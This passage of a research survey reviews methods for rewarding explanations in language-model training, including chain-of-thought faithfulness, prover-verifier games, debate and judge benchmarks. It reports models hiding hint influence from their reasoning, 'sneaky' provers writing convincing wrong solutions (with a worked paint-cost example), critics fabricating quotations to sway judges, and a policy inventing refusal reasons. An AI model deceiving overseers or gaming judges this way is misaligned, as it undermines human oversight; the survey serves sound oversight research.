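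Even the shuffling reward had drawbacks, because the trained model deferred to hints more often and was less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Its sycophancy score was 0.218, compared with 0.139 for the outcome reward. If that score is roughly the share of answers that hints changed, the formula for undetected influence gives 0.218 × 0.66, or about 14%, compared with 11% for the outcome reward. The model admitted a larger share of its deference, but it deferred so much more often that the amount it didn't admit may also have grown.

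Overall accuracy can hide such changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning and most of the methods designed to improve faithfulness produced models with near 75% accuracy, the score a model would get by always following the hints. Only the problems with wrong hints could show whether a model had learned arithmetic.

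*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes measuring faithfulness by counting how often models acknowledge a hint, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In one of its examples, a hint leads the model to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which leads it to the hinted answer. The written reasoning may well have produced the answer, so calling it a fabrication would be wrong. But the explanation is still incomplete for detecting outside influence, because a reader couldn't tell from it that the model would have read the phrase differently without the hint.

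### The case for leaving reasoning unrewarded

Penalising what a policy's reasoning says can make the reasoning less informative, because the policy can avoid the penalty by leaving a thought out instead of changing what it does. This gives developers a reason to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. They can hide it from the reward model, score only the answer or final response, and read the reasoning for signs of trouble. If it shows the policy exploiting a flaw in the reward, they can fix the flaw and train again. Turpin and colleagues suggest this, as well as discarding suspicious responses during deployment, as long as nobody trains the policy to get past the filter.

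Reasoning can be unfaithful even when it isn't rewarded, because removing an incentive to conceal a cue doesn't create an incentive to disclose it. Turpin and colleagues' ordinary reinforcement learning run neither rewarded nor penalized the reasoning, and the policy still acknowledged the cue in only about 11% of the answers that the cue had driven. In the CRoS experiments, the outcome reward slightly lowered the rate of acknowledgement.

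Unlike a penalty on bad thoughts, methods that reward disclosure reward the policy for admitting it used a cue and don't penalize it for using one. They work only where developers can test what influenced an answer, which mostly means cues the developers planted. If nobody has thought of a cue, developers can't use the reward to distinguish honest omissions from dishonest ones, and they may learn more from reasoning that the policy had no incentive to polish. Developers can combine the two approaches by rewarding a separate report on what the policy did and leaving its private reasoning unrewarded. However, the same network writes both texts, so pressure on the report may still change the reasoning.

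## Checkability: rewarding explanations that a reader can verify or learn from

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, as long as a reader can use it to check that answer. In the fraction example, a pupil could confirm the division in response D even though the model had copied its answer from a key. Because checkability depends on the reader, a reward for it has to be based on testing that reader or a stand-in, usually a small language model.

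### What the reader has to get right

To show that explanations are checkable, a reader must accept most right solutions and few wrong ones, even when the wrong ones are written to convince. A high acceptance rate for right solutions isn't enough, because a reader who accepts everything has one too. Suppose a reader accepts 95% of a policy's right solutions and 10% of its ordinary mistakes, but 60% of the wrong solutions from a policy trained to fool that reader. The explanations would look checkable in an ordinary test, but only because the test included no solutions written to mislead the reader.

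Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, turn this into two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the policy writes a right solution and the judge accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the judge rejects every wrong solution that any policy of the same type could write.

We can't expect neural networks to meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for high acceptance of right solutions and low false acceptance under a limited set of attacks. Such tests can show that a judge is unsound but can't prove that it is sound, because a new attack might still work.

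### A game between provers and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained models to meet relaxed versions of these conditions on grade-school maths problems with known answers. They call the policy a "prover" and the judge a "verifier". Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier in the main experiment had used only about a thousandth of the prover's computation in its original training. A prompt told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round had three steps:

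1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its first examples came from the untrained prover, and later rounds added examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained against this fixed verifier with reinforcement learning, playing each role half the time.
3. The prover's new solutions, including wrong ones that had fooled the verifier, went into the training data for the next verifier.

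Both models restarted from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's data carried over.

To calculate the prover's reward, the researchers took the verifier's scores for a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracted the batch average from each. The table shows the reward for a solution that scored s points above average and for one that scored at or below average.

| Role | Right answer, s above average | Wrong answer, s above average | Average or below |
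|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +s | −s | −1 |
| Sneaky | −s | +s | −1 |

Both provers do best when their solutions are convincing, but the helpful prover's must be right and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. In an idealised version of the game, Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first is complete and sound. If a wrong solution could still fool the verifier, the sneaky prover would switch to it. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, but real training finds only some of them.

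Because of the flat penalty of −1, the helpful prover can earn less for an unconvincing right solution than for a slightly convincing wrong one. An alternative reward fixed this by always ranking solutions that fit the prover's role above those that don't, but it worked worse. Under it, the two roles developed different styles, so a verifier could learn to identify the role instead of finding errors. Under the main reward, a small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but barely better than chance in the last.

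### Effects on verifiers and human graders

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against them with three different rewards. Verifiers from later rounds generally took more training to fool. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation resisted all three attacks for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. The main verifier, ten times smaller than that, remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4, counting from 0. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the main one, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

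In the main human study, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The researchers had also trained a comparison prover with only an outcome reward. It learned to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and its writing later became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than those of the untrained prover. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained prover's and were correct more often.

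But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other.

The human study also leaves soundness mostly untested. Its wrong solutions came from provers trained to give correct ones, so it measured how well people spot ordinary mistakes. Only a pilot study with ten contractors included the sneaky prover's solutions. The contractors' accuracy on these fell over the rounds, but they judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The paper calls the pilot potentially flawed. A decline would make sense, because the verifier, unlike the contractors, learns from each round's deceptive solutions.

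One late sneaky solution answers a problem about two flatmates who want to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. Every other step is sound, so a grader who follows the argument without redoing the division will accept it.

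The game also shares a weakness with answer checkers, because it labels solutions "right" or "wrong" by their final answers alone. If a helpful prover reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, its solution would count as right, and training would teach the verifier to accept it.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee argue that the legibility tax arises because one model has to both find the answer and explain it simply. In their version of the game, a "solver" trains only to get right answers and is then frozen. A "translator" reads the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution for a small verifier. A sneaky translator tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and it receives the true answer so that it can avoid giving it.

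The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong. It loses 2 points if it changes the answer or if its version scores no better than average with the verifier. Otherwise, if its version scores s standard deviations above average, it gains s points when the solver was right and loses s points when wrong.

This doesn't teach the translator to expose the solver's mistakes. Because the researchers compared four versions at a time, no score can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so a convincing version of a wrong answer always loses less than an unconvincing one. The verifier has to protect against wrong answers by learning to reject them.

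Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B as both solver and translator, with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with only 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. In the second of two rounds, the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier, which suggests the verifier had become more robust.

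The results show that a second model, the translator, can rewrite solutions without losing accuracy. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the translator only has to copy the answer. Kim and Lee ran no human study, so the results don't show that people can check the rewritten solutions. They report only that the outputs generally became shorter and more structured. The comparison also puts the ordinary game at a disadvantage, because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of the loss.

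Their paper calls a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker condition than reporting what caused that answer. If the solver had reached 1/4 by cancelling the sixes in 16/64, the translator could write out a proper division instead. That explanation would let a pupil check the result without showing a developer the solver's bad method.

### Paying an explanation for what a student learns

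A reader can also use an explanation to learn how to solve similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) bases a reward on this. A "teacher" model is given a problem and its solution, so it only has to explain how to get from one to the other. The teacher gets a higher reward when a student model, given the problem and the explanation, assigns a higher probability to the known solution.

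Leaving out two small terms, the reward is

R = average log P(solution token | problem, explanation) − λ × average KL divergence

The student supplies the probabilities in the first term. The second term, a KL divergence, compares the teacher's and the student's predictions for each token of the explanation. The teacher is given the solution, while the student is given only the problem and the explanation so far. The divergence is large when a step would seem natural only to someone who already knew the solution. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3. The omitted terms give a little extra weight to the least likely solution token and the most surprising step, because averaging over a long text could obscure them.

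The penalty is meant to stop the teacher from leaking the answer. Suppose one explanation just repeats the solution and raises the student's average log-probability for the solution to −0.02, close to the maximum of 0. Another explanation works through the problem and reaches only −0.30. Without the penalty, the first explanation would earn the higher reward. If the average KL divergence is 1.0 for the first and 0.2 for the second, a penalty weight of 3 brings their full rewards to −3.02 and −0.90, so the second earns more.

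Cetin and colleagues confirmed that the penalty matters by training a teacher without it. The teacher learned to repeat the solution, which made the known answer look almost certain but taught students nothing useful. Students trained on its explanations averaged 34.1% on three maths and science tests, down from 39.2% before any training.

With the full reward, a 7-billion-parameter teacher did better than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, even though other researchers had already edited DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for teaching. The table shows the students' average scores on the same three tests.

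| Student | Explanations studied | Before training | After studying DeepSeek-R1 | After studying the 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7B | 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B | 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32B | 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The advantage with 17,000 explanations is small. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one of the three tests, each student of the 7B teacher solved only one more than the student it was compared with. Another experiment gives better evidence that the reward measures how well an explanation teaches. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations for every problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.89.

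Rewarding explanations that a student can learn from does not test whether they help a reader check an answer. The student never has to reject a wrong answer, and the reward is calculated as if the given solution were correct. A teacher given 2/3 as the value of 16/64 would earn reward for making that wrong answer seem likely to the student. The method therefore improves explanations only where developers already know the correct answers.

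### Debate and verified quotations

In debate, two models argue for different answers, or one model attacks another's solution, and a weaker judge decides. The judge therefore sees an explanation challenged while evaluating it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than their judges.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its best-known early support. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and the arguments. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. In the comparison condition, called "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it.

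| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mostly through best-of-N sampling, in which another model picked the argument most likely to win. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did.

In consultancy, the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, where a is how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right and b is how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong. If persuasion raises a from 0.85 to 0.95 and b from 0.40 to 0.60, accuracy falls from 72.5% to 67.5%. If the consultant always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50%. A policy that learns to persuade an unopposed judge creates the same problem.

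In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so only the difference between them matters. Khan and colleagues measured it with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If g is a model's rating when it argues for right answers minus its rating when it argues for wrong ones, the judge picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

A 100-point gap gives 64% and a 200-point gap gives 76%. The gap grew as the models became more persuasive, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

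The human judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In consultancy, judges most often erred because they failed to get the crucial quotation from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent has a reason to supply that quotation. In debate, judges most often erred because the model defending the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

Opposition alone wasn't enough. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the model judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, since the side with the wrong answer could invent its own version of the story. Accuracy was highest when the models could quote but not argue. Free-form explanation helped the wrong side more than the right one, and the verified quotations limited that advantage.

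### Debate without hidden evidence

Most judges of maths or code can see the whole problem, so a debater can't help them by quoting text they haven't seen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate as a source of reward labels in this setting. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic of the same strength decided whether to agree. A weaker judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. Neither model had to defend a position it would have rejected, which makes the comparison with consultancy fairer than in earlier experiments.

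Debate improved the labels for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did much less checking once it could summarise the critic. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test whether their models meet both conditions before relying on debate. They could also use a single critique to save computation, since further rounds made no measurable difference.

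Debate may help people judge claims more accurately even when it doesn't help some models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They deliberately had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

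The gain for people is real but modest, since guessing between the two claims would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper presents as a sign that the benefit carried over, but its own test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of transfer. The judges may have done worse than those in the experiment by Khan and colleagues partly because these debates had no quotation checker.

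### Training a policy against its critic

The experiments above used debate to judge answers, not to train the models that wrote them. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline runs, the policy learned to impersonate its judge. They also trained it with a critic. The same model wrote a solution and then, as the critic, attacked a solution. The weaker judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

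Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's 72.6% and the answer checker's 77.3%. It stayed near that peak as training continued, unlike the baseline's accuracy. The judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before. The policy still took unjustified shortcuts, but it no longer used the tricks seen in the baseline.

The critic was limited to 50 to 150 words. Without this limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They admit that the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

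Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded when the solution lost, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. A program that verified quotations could catch the made-up ones. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

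Other work from 2026 is less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. They also describe a study by Gould and colleagues in which adding a critic improved accuracy, but using best-of-N to select the critic's most successful attacks added little.

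Kenton and colleagues measured only whether the final answers were right, so their results don't show that the solutions became easier to check or that their steps were valid. A wrong step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so a judge told to rule on the answer alone may still have to solve the problem after the critic finds a bad step.

Debate also depends on the two sides opposing each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' training, the two sides' rewards always added up to 1 before penalties for format and length, so cooperation couldn't raise the total. That removes one incentive to collude, but it wouldn't stop a model whose earlier training had given it another reason to mislead the judge.

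## Measuring whether rewarding explanations makes a model more reliable

Most training experiments measure only how often the policy's final answers are right. Reliability also depends on whether people can trust the policy's confidence and its answers to reworded questions. Researchers can attribute an improvement to the reward for explanations only if they also compare the policy with one trained the same way without that reward.

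### Four measures of reliability

Accuracy should be measured on problems that the policy didn't see in training. Even then, it can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. If 98% of sentences are irrelevant to a claim, a policy that labels every sentence irrelevant is 98% accurate but never finds evidence. Averaging the F1 scores for the three labels (supports, contradicts, irrelevant) reveals this failure, because two of the scores are 0 and the average is only about 33%.

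Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the group. Suppose a policy states 90% confidence for 80 answers, of which 60 are right, and 50% for 20 answers, of which 10 are right. The gaps are 15 points and 0, so the ECE is 12 points.

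That policy is right 70% of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 70%, its ECE would fall to 0, but its confidence would no longer help anyone find the wrong answers. Error detection therefore needs its own measure, commonly AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In this example, giving every answer the same confidence would lower the policy's AUROC from about 0.6 to 0.5, even though it would make the policy perfectly calibrated.

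Consistency is how often a policy gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Researchers can measure it without an answer key, but a policy that always repeats the same mistake is perfectly consistent. Counting the questions that the policy gets right in every wording is more informative. A policy with 70% accuracy on each of two wordings could answer between 40% and 70% of the questions correctly in both.

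### Evidence from weakest to strongest

Researchers support claims about explanation rewards with several kinds of evidence, and each leaves a different gap.

| Evidence | What it can show | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rate the explanations higher | The explanations read better | The answers may be no better |
| The reward model does better on a benchmark | It ranks a fixed set of responses well | The policy may learn to write other kinds of response |
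| Best-of-N picks better answers | It ranks the policy's own responses well | Training may push the policy much further |
| The trained policy scores higher with another judge | The gain isn't peculiar to the training judge | The two judges may share a weakness |
| The trained policy does better against ground truth, or with people who have enough time | The answers are better | The explanation reward may not be the cause |

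### What a rating of an explanation reveals

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested ratings on explanations that a program can check exactly. A set of rules denies a request, such as an application for a benefit, and a language model explains why. The program then checks whether changing the facts the explanation cites could get the request approved. If so, the explanation is "recourse-valid".

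In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. The explanation from Gemma-4-12B, an open model, included only the assets. It was true, but a family that acted on it and reapplied would be denied again because of the home. An explanation is recourse-valid only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every separate reason for the denial. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar tested, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons had no single true reason that was enough for a recourse-valid explanation.

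Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations of such denials, written by 20 models, from 1 to 5. They rated whether the stated reasons were correct and whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved. The AUROC is the probability that a recourse-valid explanation gets a higher rating than one that isn't.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, correct reasons | AUROC, outcome of the change |
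|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The low figures for correct reasons are partly expected, since a true reason can be useless as advice. But the same ratings also barely distinguished explanations that gave a real reason for the denial from those that didn't (AUROC 0.54–0.56), and the judges approved almost everything. A question about the outcome worked much better if the judge was strong enough to answer it. A general question about quality also worked fairly well for GPT-6 Luna, with an AUROC of 0.89 when it was the only question asked.

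Recourse validity is a lenient standard because it counts any change to the cited facts, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. Arunkumar asked three small models to tell people what to change, then applied their advice as written. The advice worked for 17–21% of explanations, although 25–34% were recourse-valid. If recourse validity were used as a reward, a model could also pass whenever any change can help, just by citing every changeable fact. Arunkumar didn't train models on this measure, so the study shows how to test explanations but not whether rewarding better ones improves a model.

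### What judge benchmarks test and predict

RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five (factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic), a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another, such as "red" to "green".

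RM-Bench uses pairs of responses to test whether a judge can detect subtle errors, including when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. JudgeBench uses pairs of responses to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, where one response is objectively right. These benchmarks score only the verdict, so a judge that picks the right response for a bad reason still gets full marks.

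Reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each. The reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

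When the two judges reached the right verdict on RewardBench 2, their stated reasons had failed to match a reference rationale in 20.1% of cases for Qwen3-14B and 36.7% for RRM-32B. This difference may explain the collapse, but two judges can differ in many other ways. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and also decided what matched them, which may have favoured judges that reason like Gemini.

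Lai and colleagues also directly compared two rewards for judges, one given for any correct verdict and the other only for correct verdicts with matching reasons. For a 14B judge, requiring matching reasons raised accuracy from 88.1% to 92.0% on RewardBench 2 and from 75.5% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3, and left it at 65.7% on a third benchmark. They report that policies trained with the resulting judges also improved. These findings and the mixed results for rationale consistency described earlier suggest that rewarding a judge's reasons can help, but not dependably.

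An accurate judge can also fail because its scores vary too little. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8B judge that did well on a fixed test but gave nearly the same reward to all four responses in every group the researchers examined. Such uniform rewards give GRPO little to learn from. A 1.7B judge gave more varied scores, and GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judged the resulting policy to be better. The samples were small, with eight groups per judge and 100 test prompts.

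In wider comparisons, too, benchmark scores are a limited guide to training results. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with best-of-N results but were less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model could train a poor policy if the two came from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and reinforcement learning results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. These values fit a ranking of just six reward models. If only six were ranked, all three correlations could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also found that a judge's agreement with a gold standard failed to predict how well the policies trained with it performed.

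### From selecting answers to training on them

Best-of-N tests a reward on the policy's own responses, but a reward that does well there won't necessarily do well in training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a reward on examples of expert reasoning for grade-school maths, with and without deliberately corrupted examples. Adding the corrupted examples raised the reward's AUROC from 77% to 85% and increased the gain from using it to rank samples from 8 points to 18, but the policy's own accuracy stayed at 56%. Although the reward ranked solutions better, its ECE rose from 22% to 31%, meaning it became worse at estimating how likely each solution was to be right.

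Researchers who train a policy often have no answer key to test it against and must use a judge instead. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies with three different judges, and a separate model rated the policies about equally good. However, one judge had rewarded longer responses, and the policy trained with it hit the length limit more often. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used the same judge for training and validation. Its validation reward rose along with the training reward, which shows that the gains extended to new prompts. But a policy that had learned to fool the judge would show the same pattern, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks checks by people or other judges.

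A separate judge may share the weaknesses of the judge used in training. In Liu and colleagues' study, the policy invented reasons for refusing requests, and GPT-4.1 also rated these highly. Checking answers against ground truth avoids this problem. When no answer key exists, people can judge the answers instead, but they need enough time and must see some deceptive answers, unlike the graders in the main study of the prover-verifier game.

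### Controls for a training experiment

Pan and colleagues point out that the training algorithm, the data and the method of sampling answers all affect the result, which makes it difficult to credit a gain to the reward. A convincing study of explanation rewards would need several controls:

- It should repeat the training with only the explanation reward removed, keeping the data, the number of steps and the other rewards the same.
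- It should include a run with random rewards as a floor. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved at maths even when their rewards were random.
- Where an answer key exists, a run that uses it as the reward gives a ceiling.
- It should match the length of the explanations, because extra text gives a policy more room to work as well as more room to persuade. A placebo can serve the same purpose. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), a model that trained with its own explanations reached 75.1% accuracy on data from a live-streaming service, compared with 71.1% with placebo explanations.
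- The final evaluation should use ground truth or a judge that had no part in the training.

The floor and the ceiling put a gain in proportion:

share of the achievable gain = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a model scores 60% after training with random rewards, 70% with an answer key and 65% with the reward under test, that reward has produced half of the answer key's gain over random rewards. This share could exceed 100% if the reward also improves the model in ways the answer key can't.

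### A worked example with a floor and a ceiling

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, published in November 2026, includes most of these controls. Agnihotri and Kapoor used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 5,584 maths problems, changing only the reward between runs. Their judge, based on a 27-billion-parameter model, is given the problem and the response, but not the answer key, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. They queried the judge twice, with the options in opposite orders, averaged the results, and corrected them with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled responses.

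For comparison, the researchers used an ordinary judge with the same base model, prompt and kind of correction. After 100 training steps, they tested each policy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using the reference answers.

| Reward | Accuracy | Share of achievable gain | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 0% | 863 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 66% | 856 |
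| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 98% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 100% | 1,049 |

The gain over random rewards was 4.0 points (95% CI 2.05 to 6.05), so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it. The result is compatible with the policy being up to 1.75 points worse than the one trained on the answer key. The 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge could be noise, because testing one saved version of the policy twice gave 74.85% and 73.90%, and each reward had only one training run.

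Training with the calibrated judge made responses about a quarter longer, probably because longer working helped the policy solve problems, not because length impressed the judge. Training with the answer key, which can't be swayed by length, lengthened responses by the same amount. The judge's average score also never exceeded the policy's true accuracy during training, as it would have if the policy had learned to fool the judge.

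The reward worked less well on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy usually failed. Policies trained only on these problems reached 74.1% on MATH500 with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key. The judge gave their responses an average score of 0.28, although only 17% were right. The two correction parameters came from an easier mix of problems and did not fit these harder ones.

All of this tests a reward for correctness. The judge reads the explanation, but only to assess whether the final answer is right, so a valid explanation earns no reward of its own. One extra run on the hard problems came closer to rewarding explanations. Right answers earned full reward, and wrong answers earned half the fraction of steps that came before the first error. For example, a ten-step solution with a wrong answer and its first error at step seven would earn 0.5 × 6/10, or 0.3. The policy trained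 this way reached 75.7%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key alone, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to +2.1 points. The study also measured the calibration of the reward but not of the policy's own confidence, so it shows a gain in accuracy but provides little evidence about the other parts of reliability.

### Adding and removing a reward for error descriptions

The most direct evidence comes from training models with and without an explanation reward. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge translations from English into Malayalam. Each model scores a translation from 0 to 100, names the types of error and describes them. The training method, ALOPE-RL, can reward all three. The reward for error types is based on their overlap with a reference list, and the reward for the description is based on how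 close it is in meaning to one written by DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers compared three sets of rewards, each with equal and unequal weights. The first set covered only the score and the output's format, the second added the error types, and the third also added the description and its length. The table shows how well the models' scores agreed with people's ranking of 1,000 translations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

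| Model | Weights | Score only | With error types | With types, description and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Unequal | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Equal | 0.550 | 0.542 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unequal | 0.292 | 0.185 | −0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Equal | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3 4B | Unequal | 0.263 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3 4B | Equal | 0.202 | 0.106 | 0.162 |

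Rewarding error types helped in two of the six comparisons and hurt in four. Adding the description and length rewards helped in three, by at most 0.056, and hurt in the other three, by 0.066 to 0.205. The researchers added these two rewards together, so the table doesn't show the effect of each one. Rewarding the score alone gave the best result for Llama and Qwen.

The paper concludes that rewards for error types play a crucial role. The evidence for this is Gemma's best result, which was 0.571 with these rewards and 0.550 without them. The description reward didn't make Gemma better at naming errors. Gemma's F1 score for error types was 0.643 without that reward and 0.621 with it.

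Information about errors still helped a lot as an input. Adding people's short remarks on each translation's errors to the prompt raised untrained Gemma's agreement with human rankings from 0.226 to 0.411. All the runs in the table had these remarks in their prompts, which may have left little for a reward on error descriptions to add.

### Other direct tests

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks such as finding the claims in a grant proposal and replying to peer reviewers. Their reward combined the correctness of the answer, use of evidence from the source, format, and what they call faithfulness. The faithfulness part measured whether the written steps were consistent with the answer, so it didn't test what had caused the answer. They removed one part of the reward at a time.

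Removing the answer reward cut accuracy at deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim from 68.75% to 7.5%. Removing the faithfulness reward often helped. Accuracy at finding claims rose from 84.75% to 99%, and all the automatic scores for replies to reviewers improved. However, accuracy at deciding between support and refutation fell to 62.5%, and the F1 score on that task fell from 71.1% to 49.7%.

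Accuracy at detecting evidence rose from 71% to 99.5%, but this was not a real improvement. F1 fell from 43.2% to 33.25%, the score for a policy that calls every sentence irrelevant. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona kept the faithfulness reward because they expected it to reduce logical errors, but the comparison offers little support for that expectation.

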